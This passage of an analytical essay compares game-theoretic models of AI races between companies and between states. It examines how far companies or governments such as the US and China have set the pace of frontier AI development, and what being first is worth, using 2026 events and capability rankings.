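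Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse, even though repetition can lead to cooperation in the simpler games. Cooperation may become possible when the model includes shared dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, proliferation and AI systems with the wrong goals.

### What changes when the players are relabelled

Fudenberg and Koh suggest in footnotes to both of their company models that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Other work uses the same game for companies and states. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* applies one set of payoffs both to the United States and China and to Anthropic and OpenAI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* treats the "teams" in the model by Armstrong and colleagues as firms, while RAND's summary of earlier research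 treats them as countries.

The table lists the assumptions of three models that apply to companies and two that apply to states. The Fudenberg and Koh column covers *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, in which companies can change speed.

| | Armstrong and colleagues (teams or companies) | Fudenberg and Koh (companies) | *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (companies) | Abraham and colleagues (states) | Roussel and colleagues (states) |
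|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | A safe win, or failing that a rival's safe win | Future profit | Financial stake in the outcome, including the prize | Gains from AGI, minus the shared cost | A safe win, minus the cost of losing control |
| Available actions | Choose a safety level once | Change speed at any time | Choose a fixed share of computing power for capability research | Baseline or accelerated, chosen once or repeatedly | Pause or race, chosen once |
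| Prize | *e*, the gap between winning and losing | More profit from a company's own progress, less from its rival's | A commercial prize that early arrival makes likelier | *A* − *B* | *W* |
| Cost of disaster | All teams get 0 | Both lose all future profit | Every company loses its stake | *c* for both if either accelerates | *C* for both if control fails |
| Information | Varies from no knowledge of capabilities to full knowledge | Full and immediate, with a delay in one version | Known payoffs, with no chance to respond later | Shared view of the payoffs, and responses only in the repeated game | Known gap and payoffs, with no chance to respond later |
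| Means of enforcement | None | The threat of renewed racing | None while racing; a common rule serves as the comparison | The threat of lasting acceleration, in the repeated game only | None |

Many of the differences between company and state models come mostly from other assumptions, such as how often the players can act. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can slow down, watch each other and speed up again, while Roussel's states choose only once. Real states can also change course. If a company model predicts restraint and a state model predicts a race, the reason may be that only the companies could respond to each other.

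Treating the competitors as states rather than companies changes the assumptions about what a disaster would destroy. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company would accept a 3 percent hazard for a 5 percent gain in profit, because it counts only the profits it could lose. A state could also lose its people and the rest of its economy. If AI made up a tenth of what the state stood to lose, the same progress would add only 0.5 percent to the total, too little to justify a 3 percent hazard, and the state would stop. On this argument, a government that took the danger seriously should be more cautious than a company.

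The size of the prize may have the opposite effect. A company that comes second can often keep selling its products, and its investors can buy shares in the winner. A state has much more to fear from coming second if it expects defeat to mean permanent subjection. Tan assumes that the loser gets almost nothing, which is more plausible for a struggle for military dominance than for a market.

States may also care more about relative power, which could lower the hazard required for pacing. In the worked example of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, pacing required a hazard above 0.1. If two states cared almost entirely about being ahead, that threshold would fall almost to zero. Each would lose almost as much from its rival's progress as it gained from its own, so both would gain very little by racing together.

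Racing would still be an equilibrium at hazards up to 0.25, as before, so a concern for relative power makes pacing easier to sustain but does not rule out a race. The result also requires each state to detect immediately when the other speeds up, which would be hard for two rival militaries.

States and companies also have different options. Two companies can end their rivalry by merging, if competition law allows it, but the United States and China can't. A government can restrict a rival's supply of chips, or attack its data centres as in Root's game, while a company that sabotaged a competitor would be committing a crime. These extra options can make both states worse off, since each has to prepare for the other to use them.

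The economist Li Gan has built a company model and a country model from the same equations for computing power, capability and safety knowledge, which makes enforcement the easiest difference to isolate. The company model, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares racing with following a common rule and assumes that the rule is enforced. The country model, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), has two countries with no authority above them. An agreement to pause works only if each country can detect cheating in time to respond, and if monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

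In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and gets about 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, that contribution falls to zero as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up. During an agreed pause, capability stays fixed but both countries keep adding computing power. A follower that secretly resumed work would therefore catch up faster the longer the pause had lasted. After a two-year pause, it would need only 5.7 months.

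At the assumed cost of monitoring, the agreement is worth keeping only while the follower would need at least 6.9 months. The pause reaches that limit after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring lets the agreement last 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. If both countries also commit to safety research that the other can verify, the agreement can last 25.5 months at the original cost.

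Countries have less time to respond when they are more evenly matched. In an illustrative scenario, a follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Even when an agreement is possible, both countries racing is also an equilibrium, as in RAND's stag hunt.

Some remedies for a company race make little sense when the players are relabelled as states. Tan proposes that whoever deploys AGI should first deposit a large sum, which it would lose if it deployed without a safety certificate. A regulator could require this of a company, but the players in Tan's model are sovereign states, and it is hard to see who could collect the money from the US or Chinese government.

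States need agreements that each side has its own reasons to keep. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose one in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a particular kind of technology. The laggard would presumably lose access to those discoveries if it broke the agreement.

A state model also relies on an assumption about companies, even if it includes none. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide their firms' choices. Roussel and colleagues treat each nation as a single rational actor, but acknowledge many smaller contests within it. If a government could not hold its companies to the baseline pace, it would not really have the choice it has in RAND's model, and the other country would have little reason to trust its promise to hold back.

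## Who has set the pace so far, companies or governments

RAND's model applies only if the US and Chinese governments decide how fast their companies go, and for most of the AI race neither government has done so. Companies founded the leading laboratories, raised the money for them and chose when to release products, usually with their competitors in mind. The major exception is the US restriction on selling advanced chips to China. In 2026 the US government also began to affect release dates, but there is little sign that it controls how fast American companies train new models.

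### A race that began between companies

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, and Google bought it in January 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI and that, if so, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Aschenbrenner used the same comparison in 2024 to argue for a government project to beat China, whereas Altman was proposing a private project to beat Google. Altman's emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

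OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit intended to be a counterweight to Google. Early in 2018 Musk told its other leaders that it was certain to fail against Google without drastic change. In 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, because it needed money on a scale similar to Google's.

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The promise would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this would remove a team from the race at the most dangerous moment. But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and it responded to Google's Gemini 3 by declaring a "code red" rather than offering help.

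Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it gave too little weight to the risks, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). They had a first version of their chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. The race began when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

Google had chatbots but had been reluctant to release them. Within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch, it announced a competitor, Bard. After Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, its head, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain.

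Anthropic's restraint in 2022 was unlikely to produce the mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe. Few people outside Anthropic knew what it was holding back, so OpenAI had nothing to respond to.

OpenAI and Anthropic were also founded by people who feared that someone less careful would win, and each added a well-funded competitor to the race. In the simplest version of Armstrong's model, an additional competitor makes the race more dangerous, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues allow that a cautious entrant can sometimes make the others more careful. Nothing in this sequence, from the sale of DeepMind to the launch of Bard, depended on a government's decision about how fast AI should advance.

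### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Companies later wrote policies that tied their own development to safety tests, and several allowed exceptions if a competitor moved first. In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards, because it would then be adding only a little to an existing danger.

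OpenAI put a similar clause in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. It could relax its requirements only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and it would have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that such measures would protect society only if other developers took similar ones.

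In February 2026, according to Time magazine, Anthropic gave up its pledge to stop training models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It kept a narrower pledge to delay development if it considered itself the leader of the race and thought the risk of disaster was significant.

The reasoning in Anthropic's footnote is the cancellation argument from the models of shared disaster. It is sound for one company at a time, but if all the leading companies hold the same policy, the least careful of them can release the others from their promises. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, this kind of threat to drop safeguards supports restraint only among companies that prefer joint restraint to racing, because a company that prefers to race loses nothing when the others drop theirs.

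These clauses are also good evidence for the company-centred account, because in them the companies say they would change their behaviour in response to a move by another developer, wherever that developer was based.

### What governments have changed

A government can affect the training of new models, the release of finished ones, or neither.

In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to export the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. It has tightened and loosened the rules several times since. These controls have probably changed the speed of AI companies more than any other government action, by slowing Chinese ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for the company and that money never had been.

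DeepSeek nevertheless came close to the best American models, partly by making efficient use of the H800, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with the first version of the rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The controls were in force throughout, but they may still have worked, since nobody knows how quickly the gap would have closed without them.

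The effects of the American government's attempts to speed up its own companies are harder to detect. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety and asked for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", which the White House published that July as the AI Action Plan. Biden's order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests but had not limited the pace of training, so revoking it mostly removed paperwork. The plan's promise of quicker permits for data centres could matter more, though only over several years.

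China's leaders talk about AI as a national project. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling a Politburo study session in April 2025 to master advanced chips and basic software, and one in 2018 to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. China's rules have been looser than this language might suggest. When the government regulated generative AI in July 2023, it dropped its draft proposals to license every service before launch and to impose a strict requirement of accuracy. It kept security assessments, the registration of algorithms and a duty to follow "core socialist values". The change probably let Chinese companies release products sooner than the draft would have, but they still had to meet requirements that American companies did not.

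The Chinese government may also have slowed a company it wanted to help. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and that technical failures had delayed the model. If the report is right, the government put independence from American suppliers ahead of speed, which a state that cared only about winning the race to AGI would not have done.

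The clearest case of the US government stopping an American company came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic had released Fable widely only that week. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that Anthropic shut both models off for every customer to be sure of complying.

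The dispute was about a possible "jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards), which Anthropic said the government had misunderstood. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Fable came back for general use, but Mythos came back only for a vetted group of American organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

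The order therefore cost Anthropic nearly three weeks of sales. It did not forbid the company to train new models, but a ban on access by any foreign national would seem to cover Anthropic's own foreign researchers, so a longer ban might have slowed research too. The order did not bind Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic told LBC and other outlets that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt" new releases by all the leading developers. That would have been something like a common rule on release, whereas a rule that binds one company mainly moves its customers to competitors.

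Government influence became less visible after that. In July OpenAI announced that it would offer its new models only to "trusted partners", in response to government requests, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of CNBC's reporting. A White House official denied that the government approved or rejected releases and said that all co-operation was voluntary. An executive order that Trump signed in June likewise asks companies to volunteer early access to their models for security checks. But the Commerce Department had just taken a competitor's best products off the market in an evening, so companies had reason to take such requests seriously.

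VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and electronic surveillance agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays their release. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He does not name the models or say how long the delays lasted. If the report is right, the government has had more influence on release dates than the White House admitted in July.

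The NSA also tried to slow AI research on mathematics that could help break encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress in this area, and the administration asked them to pause the work. Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, for the companies to confine the research to small teams working closely with the NSA.

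In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that they had restricted access to their findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods, but they did not announce a pause. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The news agency AFP, in the Khaleej Times article, took the statement to mean that the companies were still running encryption tests, while VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had paused. The request has therefore changed who may do the research and who may see the results, but its effect on speed is uncertain. It concerned only one subject, not the training of more capable models in general.

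Two other moves that autumn affected the companies less directly. Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose responsibilities include the NSA, to lead a new body called the "Super Intelligence Force". CBS News and Axios reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI and later testimony from Anthropic's executives. An investigation costs money and can make a company more cautious about what it releases, but neither move set a limit on development.

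### One state, several players

Abraham and colleagues assume that each country's companies follow its national priorities, and that a government can always accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk. They know this is a simplification, and describe several overlapping races among states, firms and researchers.

The American record fits state-centred accounts badly. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic make Claude available for "all legal purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a supply chain risk, a term the government usually applies to firms tied to foreign adversaries. Yet the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's most powerful model, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*.

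Anthropic went to court twice. News Anyway reports that an appeals court refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's decision, while a judge in the other case issued an injunction that paused the label. Within a few months, one part of the government was trying to cut Anthropic off, another was relying on its model, and the courts had ruled both for and against the company. A foreign government would have struggled to work out America's strategy from these events.

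Companies do not act as single players either. In 2018 Google's employees pressed it to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that AI workers influence relations between states because their skills are scarce and they decide how systems get built. Reis accepts, however, that their resistance seems to have weakened.

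A one-player model can still be useful if the government would win any serious disagreement with its companies. The June order is evidence that Washington can win such a disagreement quickly when it wants to stop something. It has no equally simple way to make a company go faster. It can offer money, chips or permits, but it can't easily reassign a private company's engineers from safety to capabilities. RAND's assumption is therefore nearly backwards for the United States, where companies accelerate unless someone intervenes and it takes government action to hold them to the baseline.

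To explain why governments rarely make that choice, Reis draws on international political economy, the study of how states and markets shape each other, and especially on Susan Strange, who argued that states had lost much of their authority to markets. On this view, a state often gains more from relying on a powerful company than from constraining it. The United States relied on its internet companies in this way, and their dominance gave it access to much of the world's information. The theory explains the AI Action Plan better than the order against Anthropic. Security agencies may be more willing to constrain a company when its product could be turned against them.

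### An offer that a state cannot make

RAND's stag hunt model can quantify how little a government has to offer abroad if it doesn't bind its companies. When the shared cost *c* is 3, a country should hold back only if it is at least 53 percent sure that its rival will do the same.

Suppose the US government promises China that the United States will stay at the baseline pace. It asks its four leading companies to comply but passes no law. The fastest company sets the country's pace, so the promise is broken if even one company races. If each company independently has an 85 percent chance of complying, the chance that all four comply is 0.85⁴, or about 52 percent.

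China should therefore accelerate, even if it is certain the American government means what it says. The United States should expect this and accelerate too, so each country gets 3 instead of the 6 it would get if both held back. With two companies instead of four, the chance would be 72 percent and the offer would be good enough.

An 85 percent chance that each company keeps its word may be too high. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, each gains by racing whatever the others do, and China should expect the promise to fail. But companies that watch each other closely might all keep their word or all break it, in which case the chance that all four keep it would be nearer 85 percent than 52.

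A binding rule changes the calculation because China then has to judge whether one government will enforce a law, rather than whether four companies will accept losing customers. If China thought enforcement 90 percent likely, it would expect a payoff of about 5.5 from holding back and 4.4 from accelerating. Washington would get only 1.4 if it bound its companies and China raced, but it could reduce that risk by making the limit lapse if China accelerated. Beijing would have to bind DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and the others in the same way before Washington could rely much on its offer to hold back.

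The restraint must also be visible to reassure a rival, although secret controls may still prevent a dangerous release. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish its order in the June dispute, and VandeHei compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime.

### Changing the price of computing power

A government can change what it costs to race instead of giving orders. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning a prize worth 1, and a disaster causes every developer a loss of *d*. Somebody outside the race, such as a government or a cloud provider, sets the price of computing power to make a disaster less likely.

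A developer's performance, *p*, and the odds that it does not cause a disaster, *s*, are

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β and *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ).

*X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of computing power that a developer uses for performance and safety, and *A* and *B* measure how productive that computing power is. The exponents α and β measure how well safety and performance grow with more computing power. The most important exponent, θ, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

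Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that a developer's odds of safety are 9 to 1, which is a 10 percent chance of disaster. If the developer then gets four times as much computing power and divides it in the same proportions, its performance doubles.

| θ | New odds of safety | Chance of causing a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.7 to 1 | 7% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 4.5 to 1 | 18% |

The dividing line is θ = α/β, which is 1 here. Jensen and colleagues find the same line when two identical developers choose both how much computing power to buy and how to divide it. More expensive computing power makes a disaster less likely above the line, because the developers cut performance by more than they cut safety, and more likely below it. They found this pattern by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, and describe it as robust but not mathematically proven. A tax on AI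 chips could therefore help or harm, depending on a quantity that regulators would find hard to measure before the systems exist.

A government could also subsidise one developer. If the subsidy is large enough, nobody else can compete and the favoured developer can afford to spend heavily on safety, so the chance of disaster falls towards zero. This is perhaps the best formal argument for a single national champion. It assumes the developer wants only to win. A developer that valued greater capability for its own sake would keep spending on performance after its rivals had given up.

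A moderate subsidy can be worse than none, because the favoured developer spends some of its cheap computing power on performance and its competitors put less effort into safety to keep up. This can happen even when the government subsidises the more careful developer. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the careful one is reliably better only if its competitor thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. When the two differ less, it may be safer to subsidise the less careful developer, because a lead reduces the pressure on it, while its careful competitor won't give up much safety to catch up.

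Export controls also change the price of computing power, making it more expensive for Chinese developers but not for American ones. In one example in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, raising the price for one of two developers makes the race safer over part of the range, provided θ is not too low. But the price-setter in the model wants only to prevent a disaster. A government that also wants its own companies to win would choose different prices, and might stop at the moderate advantage that is dangerous in the model.

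### How companies use the China argument

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. According to Abiri, the belief has spread partly because it suits companies that would rather not have the rules.

Much of Abiri's evidence comes from March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for its Action Plan. OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and warned that state laws on AI could undermine national security. Google, also citing national security among its reasons, asked for a federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. The argument is older than the present race. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing in 2018 included the reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, in case anyone proposed it.

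These documents show that companies make the argument, but they are weaker evidence of why they make it. The companies were writing to an administration that had asked how to keep America dominant, so they had reason to use its language. Anthropic's reply also asked the government to build the ability to test powerful AI systems quickly, which suggests that the company did not only want to be left alone.

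The debate over chips is a better test of motive, because companies draw opposite conclusions from the same threat. Nvidia, which sells chips, has argued that export controls help China by creating a market for Huawei. Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, wants stricter controls. Each company's view of what would beat China matches its commercial interest. Both may be sincere, but a government should not rely on either company's account of what the race requires.

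The obvious reply is that the threat is real, regardless of who finds it convenient. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on independent tests in July 2026 and beat them on some, according to Reporter.gr. David Sacks, the White House's former head of AI policy, called this worrying and warned that too much bureaucracy could cause the United States to lose its lead. American intelligence officials feared that China might steal the cryptography research and use it to break encryption. Abiri also accepts that AI raises real national security problems, and disputes only that deregulation solves them.

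The reply is right about the threat, but the threat is an argument for some rules as well as against others. If China might steal American research, that is a reason to require better security at the companies that hold it. A delay also doesn't necessarily end the American lead. If Chinese developers are six months behind and a new rule makes each American release a month late, the lead falls to five months and stays there, as long as work on the next model continues. A rule that halted training would eliminate the lead in about six months unless the Chinese developers stopped too. Companies often argue against both kinds of rule by saying that China will overtake the United States, but that argument is much stronger against a halt in training than against a one-month delay in releases.

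### What would count as state control

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, contrast two of the courses AI development might take. In a "Light-Touch" world, private companies develop AI with limited government intervention. In a "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and establish control over its development worldwide. They wrote in May 2025 that the world was close to "Light-Touch", but that they had seen no credible account of how it could last. They expected governments to want more control as AI became more important to armies and economies.

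The interventions of 2026 are a step in the direction that state-centred accounts predicted, but they are still far from the kind of national project Aschenbrenner predicts for 2027 or 2028. A government can keep a dangerous product off the market, as it does with medicines, without deciding how fast an industry does research.

The most important sign of state control would be a government deciding whether large training runs go ahead, and not only who may use the finished models. It would have to do this for all the leading companies, since any left out would set the pace. Funding matters too, because companies have to keep releasing products that sell as long as customers and private investors pay for most of the research. If governments paid for most of it instead, companies could ignore the market but would have to satisfy the government.

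Disputes between companies and governments are better evidence of who sets the pace than agreements, because a company that does what it already wanted to do might appear to be following national strategy. In June 2026 the US government kept Anthropic's models off the market for nearly three weeks against the company's wishes. When the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all legal purposes, Anthropic refused, and a judge paused the resulting penalty. When the NSA wanted companies to pause cryptography research, they restricted the work but appear to have continued it. All three disputes were about who could use a model or what companies could study with it. There has been no comparable public dispute over training, in which a government told a leading American company to stop, or to continue when the company wanted to stop.

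## How much it is worth to be first

Companies and governments hurry because they expect to benefit from coming first, and most results in race models depend on how much they expect to benefit. A bigger prize can turn RAND's stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, and it lowers safety in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. In the two-state model by Roussel and colleagues, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 roughly halves the harm a disaster must threaten before two evenly matched states can both keep to a pause, from 1.59 to 0.81.

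The value of being first depends as much on how long the prize lasts as on its size. In a patent race, the winner takes the whole prize, which is awarded only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the prize is a continuing profit that depends on how a company's capability compares with its rival's, so a company that falls behind can win it back. State-centred accounts tend to assume that the winner gains a permanent military advantage.

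Suppose a lead earns a company an extra $10 billion a year, and a disaster would destroy the whole company, worth $500 billion. If the lead lasts seven weeks, it is worth about $1.3 billion, and the company should not add more than about 0.3 percentage points to the chance of disaster to get it. If the lead lasts forever and the company discounts the future at 10 percent a year, the lead is worth $100 billion, and the company would accept up to 20 percentage points.

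### Who has held first place

The leading AI model has typically held its lead for about seven weeks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Epoch counts 17 leading models after GPT-4, up to June 2026, and none led for as long as 100 days.

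Companies have held the lead for longer than individual models because OpenAI often broke its own record. The table shows how many days each company led, based on the record-setting models in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Developer | Days in first place since 14 March 2023 | Share of the time | Longest unbroken run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,020 | 81% | 352 days |
| Anthropic | 208 | 16% | 84 days |
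| Google | 39 | 3% | 23 days |

Until June 2026, whenever OpenAI lost first place in Epoch's scores, it regained it within 12 weeks. The leader has since become harder to identify. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, or about three weeks of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. In an earlier version of the scores, the OpenAI model was still slightly ahead.

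Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra then took the top of the index with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164, though Fable remained ahead at programming. By November the top two were newer models from the same companies, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) tested both on Epoch's own tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and neither met the organisation's standard for an employee.

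Other rankings have had different leaders. In November, Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The choice of tests can determine the order. In September, Artificial Analysis revised its index twice in a week, and Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra fell from five points to two and then to none, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*.

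Two companies can each be first at something that customers will pay for. A race model that gives each player a single capability number leaves out this possibility.

### How far behind the followers are

Every model that has led Epoch's index since 2023 is American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, never by less than four or more than 14. Estimates of whether the gap is closing conflict:

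- In May 2026, US government testers put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and thought the gap was widening, while Artificial Analysis's index showed it holding steady, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.
- In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, as reported in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.
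- In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of only 3 percent on one benchmark, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.
- In late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and Fable 5.2 scored 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag could grow to nine months.

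Some of these estimates are in months and others in points on a test. Converting a 3 percent gap into months requires knowing how fast scores on that test rise.

The lag also depends on what the leaders allow. Tom's Hardware attributes its recent growth partly to tighter American rules on renting chips in Asian data centres, and partly to better defences against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. Several Chinese developers deny relying on distillation. If it does explain much of why the lag is short, following is a cheap strategy only while the leaders' models can still be distilled.

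### What customers pay for

A lead of a few months is worth little commercially unless customers will pay more for the better model, and many still do. According to The Decoder, Sam Altman wrote in 2026 that he kept wanting models to be cheaper and faster, but that being smarter still seemed to matter most. As an example of switching to a cheaper model, the same article cites Cursor, a coding tool that built its own model on top of a Chinese open-weight one, which made it much cheaper than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

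More customers may be able to switch to cheaper models. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the tasks that had lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Frontier developers also compete with each other on price. When GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied on Artificial Analysis's index, Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable cost $7.63.

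Revenue has not closely tracked which company is in first place. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to its November securities filing, although OpenAI led Epoch's index for most of that time. The writer Benjamin Todd put the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $100 billion in July, so Anthropic probably had more than half of it. Its strength in programming may have been worth more than first place overall.

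DeLong argues in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that if the best model's edge over the rest has shrunk from 26 to 6 percent, the market is no longer winner-take-all. China may show where that leads, with more than 1,100 language models, a price war, and an AI industry that a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst cited by Mint thinks might stay unprofitable until 2030. If customers cared only about capability, such a small lead would be worth little. So far the American market looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's continuing contest than a patent race.

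### Could a small lead grow?

The leader might widen its lead if its own models sped up its research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

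Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. The redactions make the estimate hard for outsiders to check. They also suggest that Anthropic thinks rivals could copy at least part of what it has learned.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the company observes or expects the acceleration. On 10 November the company announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore weaker evidence of a self-reinforcing lead than METR's estimate, which itself covers only one company.

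A company can speed up its research without lengthening its lead. Suppose company A builds a model that doubles the speed of its research, and company B builds an equally good one two months later. By then, A is ahead by four months of progress at the old speed. But B now works at the new speed and can cover that distance in two months, so it is still two months behind.

However, the difference in capability on any given day has doubled. That may matter to a state that fears attack, even if it doesn't matter to a customer who can wait two months.

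For the lead to grow in months as well, A needs something B can't get, such as chips bought with its extra revenue or a research model it keeps to itself. If B can rent A's models or learn from their output, the lead may shrink. According to The Decoder, OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have said their models are already speeding up their research, so A may not be the only developer with this advantage.

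Public scores showed no company pulling ahead of the trend by September 2026. Epoch AI's trend from September 2024 to June 2026, extended to that month, gives a frontier score of 165 or 166, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. This is only weak evidence against acceleration, because a one-point gain on the index does not correspond to a fixed amount of research, and companies may not release their best models.

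### What first place would give a state

Aschenbrenner's plan calls for a lead of about two years, well beyond the largest gap with China that Epoch has measured.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner of the race could completely dominate the losers. Roussel and colleagues, who include Dung, call this an important challenge to the assumption of a decisive advantage. Their winner's advantage, *W*, depends partly on how quickly winning the race turns into military strength.

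If both countries needed two years to turn a new model into working weapons, a country seven months ahead would be the only one with those weapons for seven months. If the follower could do the same work in 17 months, both would have them at the same time. To make its advantage permanent, the leader would have to use that time to stop its rival from catching up, and Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear-armed state would apply.

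The best reply is that past lags are a poor guide to a much faster race. If AI made research ten times as fast, a seven-month lead would amount to almost six years of progress at the old speed. That might be decisive, especially if a sudden jump gave the follower no warning.

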